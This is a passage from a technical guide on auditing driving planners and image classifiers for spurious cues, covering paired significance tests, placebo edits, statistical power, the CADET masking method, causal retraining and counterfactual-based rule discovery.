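This exact version of the test is conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 situations with no real effect. At a nominal threshold of 5%, the rate averaged only 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. With 32 flips the choice hardly matters, since the mid-p value is 0.0003. With seven flips one way and one the other, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039. Because these values fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, the auditor should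 choose the version before seeing the results.

The auditor then makes placebo edits in the same 200 scenes, repainting the parked car's lamps without switching them on. Nine decisions flip from go to stop and seven flip from stop to go, a net change of one percentage point towards stopping (exact test, p ≈ 0.80). There is no sign that editing itself pushes the model towards stopping, but it does change individual decisions, since the placebo caused half as many flips as the real edit.

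The auditor should compare the decisions for the two edited images directly, because a significant result for one edit and an insignificant one for the other don't by themselves show that the edits differ in effect. The model stops in 18 more scenes after the real edit than after the placebo. The two decisions can disagree in at most 48 scenes (32 + 16), which would split 33 to 15 and give p ≈ 0.013. Any overlap between the two sets of flips makes p smaller, so the lit lamps had an effect beyond that of editing.

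Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net effect. If 20 decisions had flipped each way, the net effect would be zero and p would be 1, even though the model would have failed 40 of the 200 pairs. The auditor should report the total number of flips alongside the net effect and compare both with the placebo.

The test also requires the auditor to choose scenes without regard to the model's original decision. If the model had driven on in all 200 original scenes, every flip would be from go to stop, and noise alone would look like a strong effect.

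For trajectory shifts, the auditor can use a shuffle test. Penzel and Denzler warn that noise alone can produce a high score, so they compare each score with 10,000 scores calculated after randomly shuffling the outputs. With paired scenes, the auditor can swap the original and edited results in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, calculate the average signed change in planned speed, and repeat this 10,000 times. If few of the shuffled averages are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the change.

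### How many pairs are enough

A p-value of 0.80 for the placebo doesn't prove that the placebo has no effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question answering, gives a formula for the smallest net effect that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. It is approximately

2.8 × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs that flip. For the placebo, d is 16/200, so the smallest reliably detectable effect is 5.6 points. An effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

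The formula also gives the number of pairs an audit needs. If 16% of pairs flip, as they did with the tail lights, detecting a net effect of 5 points takes about 500 pairs, and detecting one of 3 points takes about 1,400. An audit needs fewer pairs if the model flips less often, because there is less noise. In an example from language processing, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that McNemar's test would detect a real difference about 25% of the time with 500 items and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

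Suppose a different model never flips in 200 independent pairs. Its true flip rate could still be around 1.5%, because the chance of seeing no flips at that rate is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. When nobody in a trial of n people has a given side effect, drug-safety researchers put the upper 95% limit on its rate at 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups too. If only 40 of the 200 pairs are night scenes, the limit for night driving is 7.5%.

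*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a report of no events is only as reliable as the methods used to look for them. In a tail-light audit, zero flips could mean that the editor left the lamps too dim to notice.

### Repeated runs

Some planners sample their paths at random, so the same image can lead to different decisions. If a planner stops at random in 10% of runs regardless of the lights, running each image once will produce a flip in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is more than the 16% in the tail-light example.

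An auditor can separate the effect of an edit from random variation by running each image many times and comparing how often the model stops. Manalu and colleagues ran their models with three seeds and compared each edited scene only with the original under the same seed, which removes some of the random variation. In each scene where they altered the model's text, they also subtracted the effect of a harmless edit. Ten runs on each of 20 scenes give a better estimate for each scene than single runs would, but the sample is still only 20 scenes.

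A simulator can add its own noise. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. They therefore treat every run as a separate random draw and pool the runs from different seeds. Comparing planned paths at a frozen moment before any collision avoids this problem.

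The official NAVSIM evaluation, by contrast, always gives the same score for the same trained model, so any remaining variation comes from training. That variation can be small or large. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that three training runs of its planner differed by less than 0.02 points on a score of about 94.5. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated the same setting in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, and found that the catastrophic failure rate on the easy scenarios ranged from 8% to 50% between training runs.

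Training noise matters if the auditor wants to credit a new training method with an improvement, but not if the audit concerns one finished model. *MOVER* (2026) reports only one training run for each of its nuScenes models and advises against interpreting a difference of 2.2 millimetres between two of them. It also treats its differences in collisions as unresolved, since the tests gave p-values of 0.14 and 0.09.

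### Many factors and shared drives

An auditor who tests 20 harmless factors at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm across the whole set to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from the m tests from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The table shows an invented audit of five factors.

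| Factor | p | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail lights of a parked car | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | Effect found |
| Red shop sign | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Effect found |
| Puddles at the kerb | 0.030 | 0.0167 | Not established |
| Billboard | 0.041 | Not reached | Not established |
| Parked bicycle | 0.600 | Not reached | Not established |

Without Holm's correction for multiple tests, the auditor would have reported four effects. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) applies the same correction to paired comparisons of driving models on matched episodes. The number of tests has to include every factor the auditor tried and every alternative measure. Someone who checks AD, FD, planned speed and flips for each factor, and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value, has run four times as many tests as someone who checks one measure.

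Browsing for striking cases is an extreme version of this. The tennis racket stood out among 3,062 removals, so judging it fairly means estimating how often at least one odd object would come first by chance. An auditor who finds such a case should test it on new scenes.

All the calculations for the 200 pairs assumed that the pairs were independent. Frames cut from the same drive share the street, the weather and often the same parked car, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each drive supplies m pairs and the outcomes within a drive have a correlation of ρ, n pairs carry about as much information as

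n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 drives, ten pairs from each and ρ = 0.3, the 200 pairs are worth about 54. Zero flips would then allow a true rate of more than 5%, instead of 1.5%.

The same problem can make a weak result look strong. If 20 of the 26 flips to "stop" came from one drive along one street at dusk, the p-value of 0.0005 would mostly reflect that street. In Counter-nuScenes, about 15 edited images share each original, so an unusual path for the original image affects all of those comparisons.

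The auditor can deal with this by treating the drive as the unit of analysis. One method is the bootstrap. The auditor draws 20 drives at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the net effect from all their pairs. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for the similarity within drives. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) applies the same principle to training runs. It tests each trained model on 60 simulated episodes per town but counts each model as one observation.

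## Telling a spurious cue from a legitimate one

If removing an object from a scene changes the planned path far more than noise or a placebo edit would, the auditor knows that the planner relies on the object, but not whether it should. Slowing down for a mailbox can produce the same trajectory shift as slowing down for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

More statistics from the training data may not show whether a cue is spurious. If drivers happened to brake near mailboxes in every town and in all weather, a mailbox would predict braking as reliably as a pedestrian does. The auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from those recordings. People can label which objects are relevant, but they have to do so for every new scene. CADET, the audit that Guo and colleagues developed, instead calculates from positions and speeds whether an object could matter.

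### How CADET scores an object

Many end-to-end planners turn the camera images into an internal list of detected objects before they plan a path. Each entry stands for one object, and the planner can output the object's position, size, velocity and class, along with the detector's confidence that the object exists. CADET changes this list without changing the images. It needs access to the planner's internals but no retraining.

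1. It blanks the entry for object i and runs the planning part of the network again. The change in the plan is rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f₋ᵢ(Q, e)‖, where f is the planner, Q is the list, e is the car's own state and f₋ᵢ is the planner without object i.
2. It divides this change by the largest one in the frame, which gives the object's influence, Ĩᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ.
3. It calculates from geometry how plausible it is that the object could affect the car, ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ.
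4. It combines the two into a score, PCRᵢ = Ĩᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ), and flags the object if the score exceeds 0.5. If ρᵢ is 0.6 or more, the score is set to zero, so CADET never flags an object that it considers plausible.

In the third step, cᵢ is the detector's confidence and πᵢ measures how much the object, or its predicted motion over the next moments, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency τᵢ is 1 − TTCᵢ/T_max, kept between 0 and 1, where TTCᵢ is the time to collision and T_max is the longest time that counts. The weight ωᵢ depends on the object's class and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. In the fourth step, σᵢ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets how much weight this variation gets. A single frame gives no estimate of σᵢ, so in that case the last factor is 1.

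In an invented frame, a mailbox stands at the edge of the lane. Blanking it moves the plan by 2.1 metres, and blanking the most influential object in the frame moves the plan by 2.5 metres, so the mailbox's influence is 0.84. The detector's confidence is 0.9, the overlap with the corridor is 0.07, the urgency is zero and the class weight is 1. The plausibility is therefore 0.9 × 0.07 × 1 = 0.063, and the score is 0.84 × (1 − 0.063) = 0.79, so CADET flags the mailbox. A van standing in the lane with the same influence and detection confidence would have an overlap of 1 and a plausibility of 0.9, so its score would be zero.

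### A test with planted cues

Real recordings don't show which of a planner's dependencies are spurious, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes, a third each in sun, in rain and at night. They also wrote a mock planner with two deliberate faults. The planner braked for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. It also braked, correctly, for vehicles and pedestrians in its way. The table gives the average influence and plausibility of each kind of object, and the score calculated from those averages.

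| Object | Influence | Plausibility | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the lane or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 (protected) |
| Pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0 (protected) |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The billboard's average influence is low because billboards didn't affect the planner in two of the three conditions. In sunny scenes, their influence must have been around 0.75, which is high enough to flag.

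The researchers compared CADET with three simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were spurious, recall is the share of spurious objects the rule flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Rule for flagging | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
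| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Testing for influence alone flagged the vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for. Testing for plausibility alone flagged hundreds of trees that had no effect on the planner. The third rule flags cues that work in some conditions and not in others, so it could not detect the mailbox. It also flagged pedestrians, because the mock planner appropriately drove more cautiously around them at night. CADET's F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added noise to the positions, speeds and confidences.

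This test suits a geometric score unusually well because every legitimate hazard is a road user in the lane or heading for it, and nearly every planted cue is off to the side. The scenes contain no traffic signals, and the mock planner is a short program with two known faults, whereas a trained network may have many overlapping ones. The result shows that combining influence with plausibility works when relevance can be judged correctly from geometry, but it doesn't show how often that is possible on a real street.

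### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available trained planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. They blanked 4,016 objects one at a time, about 50 per frame, and recorded the relative change in the planned path. Blanking a relevant road user (plausibility of at least 0.6) changed the path by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one (plausibility below 0.2). The unrounded ratio is about 9.5, so this planner responds mostly to relevant road users.

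However, the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame moved the plan by 0.048 on average, slightly more than the average relevant one. The researchers conclude that SparseDrive's plan sometimes depends as much on an irrelevant object as on a relevant one.

That comparison is between a maximum and a mean. The largest of dozens of small effects will be well above their average even if the planner doesn't rely especially on any one object. Similarly, when Panda and colleagues ranked their removals, some object had to come first in every scene. A fairer comparison would be between the most influential irrelevant road user and the most influential relevant one in the same frame. A placebo would also help, because blanked entries may not have appeared in the planner's training data, and some of the change may come from the blank itself.

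Dividing by the largest change in the frame causes a related problem. On an empty road where nothing moves the plan by more than a few centimetres, the object with the largest effect still gets an influence of 1. If it stands beside the road, CADET flags it. An auditor using this score should therefore also use placebo runs to set a minimum for the unscaled change rᵢ.

CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame, while influence alone flagged 2.26. The real frames had no labels, so the difference shows only that CADET is more selective.

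### Masking and the usual error score

CADET can also blank the flagged entries while the car is driving and rerun the planner without changing its weights. Guo and colleagues call this repair test-time causal masking.

On the 81 frames, masking raised the average distance to the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. With so few frames, that collision rate may come from a single point on a single path. As with the blank camera images, the distance hardly changed because it depends largely on the car's own motion. The flagged objects had an average influence of only 0.056, so removing one or two shifts a three-second plan only slightly.

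Guo and colleagues take the result as evidence that the usual score can't detect whether a planner relies on the right cues. If so, the score also can't confirm that the repair worked. Both scores became slightly worse, and the same figures would appear if the flagged dependencies had been too weak to matter.

As a side effect, masking also reduced the average influence of the relevant road users inside the planner from 0.047 to 0.033, or about 30%. The researchers describe this as largely preserving the planner's legitimate responses. A loss of that size needs a separate test, because the car must still brake for pedestrians.

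### Circular metrics

Guo and colleagues measured the benefit of masking with a stability score. The test removes or alters irrelevant objects and measures how far the plan moves, and a plan that doesn't move scores 1. A second score, which can be called correct response, is the share of cases in which the plan moves the right way when something relevant changes, such as the car ahead braking. The team applied several filters to the mock planner.

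| Objects the filter deletes | Share deleted (%) | Stability | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Randomly chosen | 13 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Most influential | 38 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| All with low plausibility | 67 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Flagged by CADET | 13 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The crudest geometric filter gets a perfect stability score of 1.00 whatever the planner has learned. It deletes every object with low plausibility, which are the same objects the stability test removes, so the test has nothing left to remove and the plan can't change. Of the objects this filter deleted, 72% were ones the planner had never relied on. The filter's correct-response score is no worse than CADET's, so this problem can't be detected even from both scores together. It can be detected only by a comparison with the planted faults, and no list of faults is available for a real planner.

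CADET's stability score has a milder version of the same defect, because the objects CADET masks are among those the test removes. Masking raised SparseDrive's stability from 0.887 to 0.896, and Guo and colleagues treat that gain as an upper bound.

An auditor can avoid circular reasoning by testing the repair with a method the repair didn't use. For example, if the filter deletes entries from the object list, the test can remove the objects from the camera images instead. If the filter uses geometry to select which objects to delete, people can pick the ones to test. Reporting how much the filter deletes also helps, because a planner that receives only a third of its usual list will naturally react less.

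### What path geometry misses

CADET would miss the fault in the opening example, where a model stops behind a stationary car only if the car's tail lights are on. The car is in the lane, so its plausibility is high and its score is zero. That score is correct for the car, but it doesn't measure the model's reliance on the lights. CADET removes whole objects, while many spurious cues are properties of objects that are themselves legitimate cues. An auditor can find these spurious cues only by changing the property and keeping the object.

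Traffic signals cause the opposite error. A signal stands beside the road or hangs above it, so the car won't collide with it, and its overlap and urgency are close to zero. If a planner stopped for a red light, the signal's influence might be 1, and its score would also be 1. CADET would flag the red light as spurious even though it is a legitimate reason to stop, and masking would then hide it from the planner.

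This couldn't happen in the SparseDrive audit, because the planner's object list covers road users and obstacles such as cones, but not traffic signals. Signals are also absent from the three kinds of map element that nuScenes planners usually detect, which the supplement to *CausalVAD* lists as lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries. An audit of the object list therefore can't show whether SparseDrive handles red lights correctly, or whether it depends on a shop sign or a reflection on a façade, since none of these has an entry to blank. Testing such cues requires editing the image.

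Parked cars are harder to judge. Michigan's official driver manual, quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Fleet Safety Tip of the Week*, lists lit brake lights, reversing lights, a flashing turn signal and exhaust from the tailpipe among the clues that a parked vehicle may pull out. CADET's plausibility formula has no term for lights, so it gives a dark, empty car and one with its reversing lights on the same value, close to zero. CADET may therefore flag a planner that slows a little for the second car, even though slowing there is good driving.

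Including the detector's confidence in the formula is risky because it can lead masking to delete a real pedestrian. If a pedestrian is standing in the lane at night and the detector is only 30% sure of it, the plausibility is 0.3 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.45 even with a class weight of 1.5, which is below the level that protects an object. If the planner is braking mainly for this pedestrian, the influence is 1 and the score is 0.55, so masking would delete the pedestrian. Confidence measures whether an object exists, but the auditor is asking whether it would matter if it did, so the auditor should leave confidence out, or at least never let low confidence justify a deletion.

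Some errors come from looking at a single instant. In the planted-cue test, CADET occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in, because its current position and speed did not yet make it a hazard. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) defines relevance more cautiously and counts an object as relevant if it could change the set of safe paths open to the car. The definition is meant for motorways, to specify which objects a perception system must detect. It allows for the car's reaction time and assumes that the other vehicle behaves in the worst way the scenario permits and can accelerate equally hard in every direction.

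The two definitions can disagree about a stationary car two metres to the side of the lane. Its time to collision is infinite, so CADET assigns it no urgency. Under a worst-case assumption, it could accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² and reach the lane in √(2 × 2/4) = 1 second. No real car moves sideways like that, but overestimating the danger is the safer error. However, far more objects then count as relevant, so an audit using this definition would accept more spurious cues as legitimate. It would still miss traffic signals, because Mori and colleagues consider only collisions with moving road users.

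Removing one object at a time can also miss a cue that many objects share. A planner might use a row of parked cars as a cue to slow down, and removing any one of them would change little. Guo and colleagues plan to address this by adding a criterion for sets of objects. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found the same problem in image classifiers that had learned eight redundant spurious cues. Changing one cue rarely flipped a decision because the other seven still supported it, and a test that counted flips detected none of the cues in three of five training runs. A test that measured the change in the classifier's output before the final decision detected all eight.

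Geometry is therefore best used to produce a shortlist. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of detection methods, finds that telling relevant features from spurious ones is very hard without common sense. It considers it natural to leave the final decision to people, but notes that they are reluctant to check large numbers of samples. At 1.63 flags per frame, a reviewer could compare every flagged object in a small audit with the expected response. The reviewer should also see a sample of the objects that CADET protected, since the tail-light fault would be among them.

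### Masking or retraining

Masking is quick and works on a planner that is already trained, but each error in the plausibility score leads to a driving error. Retraining aims to stop the planner from learning the spurious cue at all. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of braking traffic that appears mostly at junctions in the training data. A planner may learn to slow down because it sees a junction, then brake at empty junctions and react late to a braking car elsewhere.

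Their method starts from a standard correction in causal inference, the backdoor adjustment. Let S be something in the scene, Y the driver's action, and Z a circumstance that affects both. The adjustment is

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, Z = z) · P(Z = z),

where do(S) means that somebody sets S instead of merely observing it. In an invented dataset, drivers slow down in 80% of frames at junctions and 10% of frames elsewhere, whether or not a billboard is in view. But 90% of the frames with a billboard are at junctions, compared with 15% of those without. Drivers therefore slow down in 73% of frames with a billboard and about 21% of frames without one, and a network could easily learn to brake for billboards. If 30% of all frames are at junctions, the adjusted figure is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% in both cases, and the billboard's apparent effect disappears.

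This calculation requires knowing Z, but nobody can list every circumstance that shapes a driver's behaviour, so Tang and colleagues approximate Z. They run a trained copy of VAD over the training data, collect its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and road users' motion, and group these into 19 typical contexts. They then add modules that estimate how much of each description comes from its context and subtract part of that estimate. They retrain the whole planner from scratch, for 60 passes through the data on eight graphics processors. The supplement to *CausalVAD* calls this a workable approximation and says it doesn't prove that the method isolates true causes.

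Compared with the small version of VAD, the retrained planner reduced the open-loop error from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. On turns, which are rare in the data, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 14.18% to 19.42%, so the planner still fails about four routes in five.

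When the researchers set the speed reading to zero, the original planner's error rose to 6.94 metres and the retrained planner's to 4.80, each about nine times its normal error. When they added noise to the internal descriptions of road users and the map, the retrained planner held up much better than the original. These tests are weaker evidence about spurious cues because none of them changes a named factor in a scene. To show that the junction fault has gone, an auditor would need pairs of scenes with the same traffic, one with a junction and one without.

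Unlike masking whole objects, retraining can in principle weaken a model's dependence on tail lights or façades. But it produces a new model, so auditors need to recheck every result for the old one.

### Why a repair needs fresh pairs

A repaired model will usually do well on the pairs used to find the fault and design the repair, so its success on them doesn't show whether the fault is gone or the repair merely fits those examples. A repair can also make other faults worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one spurious cue can increase its reliance on others.

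Alavi explains how this can happen with a simple model that adds up a weight for each cue. In an invented example, a blocked lane adds 2 to a planner's score for stopping. Lit tail lights add 3 and dark ones subtract 3, while a junction adds 2 and its absence subtracts 2. The planner stops if the total is above zero. The table shows its totals for a stationary car in the lane, before and after a repair that makes the planner ignore junctions.

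| Tail lights | Place | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | Junction | 7 | 5 |
| Lit | Open road | 3 | 5 |
| Dark | Junction | 1 | −1 |
| Dark | Open road | −3 | −1 |

Before the repair, the planner stopped for a dark car at a junction because one spurious cue happened to cancel the other. After the repair, it drives into that car. The lowest total has improved from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this kind of model, accuracy in the worst group of cases never falls when a repair covers more cues. But individual groups can still get worse, and an audit that tested only the junction would report a success.

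The same pattern appeared in trained networks. Alavi used photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the species. Retraining the network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Retraining it to ignore the watermark lowered its accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Retraining it to ignore both brought accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%. In another experiment, retraining a network to ignore four of the eight cues it had learned lowered its accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading. These were image classifiers, so the size of the effect on a planner is unknown.

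Retraining on edited images can also train the model on wrong labels, because an edit may change the correct answer while the label stays the same. In the bird experiment, Alavi let through some edits that swapped the bird for one of the other class but kept the old label. When the repair covered only the background, 5% of such edits lowered accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. In driving, an editor might erase a stopped car along with its tail lights while the training label is still "stop". Someone should check a random sample of the edits for changes to the correct decision before training starts.

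The fresh pairs should include new scenes for the factor that failed, made with a different editing tool if possible. They should cover factors the old model passed, since the repair may have removed a cue that was hiding another fault. They should also include legitimate cues, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a signal turning red, in case the repair has made the planner less sensitive to everything.

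## From single pairs to a tested claim about the model

Suppose a classifier predicts from a photograph of a street whether the car can turn right. An auditor adds another car to the left lane, and the answer changes from "can" to "cannot". A car in the left lane doesn't block a right turn, so the answer should have stayed the same, and the classifier has failed this pair. Even after ruling out noise and traces of editing, the auditor has learned about only one scene. The classifier might react to every car on the left, or only to white vans at dusk.

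One flip in one randomly chosen scene is compatible with any true flip rate above about 5%. If the scene came from a search for flips, the rate could be even lower, because the search keeps altering the scene until the answer changes. *NoMatterXAI* (2024), a study of text classifiers, likewise notes that individual predictions can't quantify a model's bias.

To make a claim about the model, the auditor turns the pair into a rule that could prove false. One such rule is that in daytime city scenes with a clear right turn, adding a car to the left lane changes the answer to "cannot" at least a fifth of the time. The auditor then makes many pairs from scenes not used to form the rule, preferably from other drives. If the answer flips in 60 of 200 new scenes and a placebo edit flips it in only five, the rule holds for daytime city scenes but remains untested at night.

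### A classifier with a planted fault

Zemni and colleagues deliberately trained a biased classifier to test whether OCTET's counterfactual images help people notice the bias. The classifier predicted only whether a right turn was possible. In its training data, vehicles on the left were also correlated with the label "cannot turn right", so a car on either side of the road could affect the prediction.

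The study had two groups of 20 people. One group saw a series of photographs, the classifier's answer to each, and a counterfactual image that changed the answer. The control group saw only the photographs and answers. Both groups then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs, without counterfactual images, and described in their own words what they had understood about the classifier.

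The people who had seen pairs predicted 70% of the answers correctly, compared with 52.5% for the control group (p = 0.0028). Guessing would get about half right, so the control group had learned almost nothing. Thirteen of the 20 people shown pairs (65%) identified the fault, and nobody in the control group did.

Zemni and colleagues scored "identified the fault" loosely, counting everyone whose description contained the word "left". That would include somebody who wrote "it checks for cars on the left and right" without realising that cars on the left shouldn't matter, and exclude somebody who wrote "traffic on the far side affects it". Still, the word appeared in none of the control group's answers, so people evidently didn't use it in passing, and the pairs must have drawn attention to the left side. With a group this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

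The people shown pairs had also seen more images than the control group, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra examples rather than the pairing. They also still mispredicted three answers in ten, so although they had noticed that the left side mattered, they couldn't reliably predict when it would.

### From pairs to rules with GIFT

In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) automated the step from pairs to a rule and tried it on the same classifier. They revised the paper in 2026, but the figures below come from the February 2025 version. The method has four stages.

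1. OCTET generates a counterfactual image for each of about 150 photographs.
2. A vision-language model lists the differences within each pair, such as a car that has appeared in the left lane or a dashboard that has become brighter.
3. A language model reads all the lists and proposes rules for what leads to each answer. It sees the answers only as "0" and "1", so it can't guess the rules from their meaning.
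4. A program tests each rule on 200 photographs, 100 with each answer. An image editor adds the named thing where it is absent and removes it where it is present, and the classifier runs again.

Before the editing in stage 4, a vision-language model checks which photographs contain the named thing, c. The program then measures how closely c is connected with the classifier's answer, y, using I(c; y)/H(c), the share of the uncertainty about whether c is present that knowing y removes. It drops the rule if this share is below 15%.

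This filter finds only correlations, so the editing is needed to test for a causal effect. Let M(x) be 1 if the classifier answers "cannot turn right" for image x, and 0 if it answers "can". Let x⁺ be the image with the named thing added and x⁻ the image with it removed. The individual effect is

e(x) = M(x⁺) − M(x) if the thing was absent, and M(x) − M(x⁻) if it was present.

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average of e(x) over all the images. The second measure, the probability of necessary and sufficient cause (PNS), is estimated as the share of images in which e(x) is +1, meaning that the classifier outputs "cannot" with the thing and "can" without it. The table gives an invented example with ten images.

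| Car in the left lane | Images | Change in the answer | e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 3 | "Can" to "cannot" | +1 |
| Added | 1 | "Cannot" to "can" | −1 |
| Added | 2 | None | 0 |
| Removed | 2 | "Cannot" to "can" | +1 |
| Removed | 2 | None | 0 |

CaCE is (3 + 2 − 1)/10 = 0.4 and PNS is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is the share of images in which the car had the opposite effect. CaCE measures the same kind of net effect as the audit of 200 tail-light pairs, where CaCE would be 0.10 and PNS 0.13. Neither measure subtracts the effect of editing itself, so an auditor should also calculate both for a placebo edit.

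On the driving classifier, GIFT produced three strong rules for "cannot turn right".

| Rule | CaCE (%) | PNS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51 | 53 |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45 | 47 |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 27 | 29 |

The planted fault came second. The top two rules differ by about 12 images in 200, so their order could be due to chance. They also overlap, because adding dense traffic to a street usually puts cars in the left lane. An auditor could separate them by adding the same number of cars to the left side in one version and to the right side in another.

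The scores don't measure how strongly a classifier relies on something. Zablocki and colleagues also tested GIFT on 12 classifiers trained to recognise simple rules, such as "the picture contains a metal object", in computer-drawn scenes. These classifiers were 96% to 99% accurate, so perfect edits should have given the true rules a CaCE close to 100%, but the scores ranged from 24% to 72%. The editor probably failed often, or left a second metal object in the picture. So a rule that scores 27% may describe something that the classifier relies on strongly but the editor can't easily change.

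GIFT still ranked the true rule first for 11 of the 12 classifiers. The exception was one trained to recognise red metal objects, for which the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately. The researchers combined the two by hand, and the combined rule scored higher than either part. Automating such combinations is harder, and the researchers describe their first attempts to do so as unsatisfactory.

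GIFT needed the pairs to find the driving fault. When the researchers asked the language model to imagine what might be wrong with a right-turn classifier, it made 15 suggestions, including rush hour, weather and bicycle lanes, but none about vehicles on the left. GIFT also missed the fault when the captions described each image separately instead of comparing the images in a pair. With comparisons, it needed at least 20 pairs to find the fault reliably, because the captions were noisy and sometimes listed changes that weren't there. Three pairs were enough for the computer-drawn scenes.

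The example in the captioning model's prompt weakens this evidence. To show the model the right format, the researchers described the differences within one driving pair by hand. The first difference they listed is that the left lane was clear and now has a car blocking it. They had picked the image at random, so this entry may just reflect the fault. But it could also have made the model more likely to mention the left lane in other pairs, and the model that wrote the separate captions was not given this example. Repeating the test with an example that doesn't involve the left lane would show whether the example had this effect.

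Zablocki and colleagues contrast GIFT's single success, on one driving classifier, with the 65% of 20 people who found the fault from the pairs alone. One success is too few to give a rate that can be compared with the 65%.

### Do pairs work better than plain examples?

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactual images with a simpler method and showed both groups of participants the same number of images. The classifier used leg position to distinguish two invented animals made of blocks. The researchers had also made body colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and the classifier had learned to use both.

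The researchers recruited 240 participants and kept 192 after excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Everyone marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. One group saw rows of generated images in which an animal gradually changed until the classifier's answer flipped. Another saw a grid of 50 different images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's confidence in its answer. The last group saw "concepts", image regions that an algorithm had grouped together, and answered correctly only about a third of the time.

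| Attribute | Correct answer | Correct with counterfactuals (%) | Correct with the grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Body colour | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | | 84.5 | 80.8 |

The averages don't differ significantly (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people recognise the importance of leg position and colour, but they also led more people to believe that the background mattered. The generated sequences had changed the background as a side effect, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for body colour. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and 12 of them took it as evidence that the background mattered. In a driving audit, a faint change in the sky or road surface could mislead reviewers in the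 same way.

Many people in every group also assumed that a relevant attribute must fit every image. If they saw blue and red animals of the same kind, they decided colour was irrelevant, and most of them missed the colour fault. If a model's reliance on an attribute affects only one decision in ten, there will be many exceptions, which is another reason to state a rule as a rate.

The study tested how well people interpret counterfactual images, which is only part of an audit. To establish which attributes mattered, Sixt and colleagues used pairs of images that differed in a single attribute. Changing the block shape flipped 3.9% of the classifier's answers, and changing the posture flipped about 3.5%. But block shape pushed the classifier's score in a fairly consistent direction, while posture pushed it either way at random. Counting flips without their direction would have made the two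 attributes look equally important.

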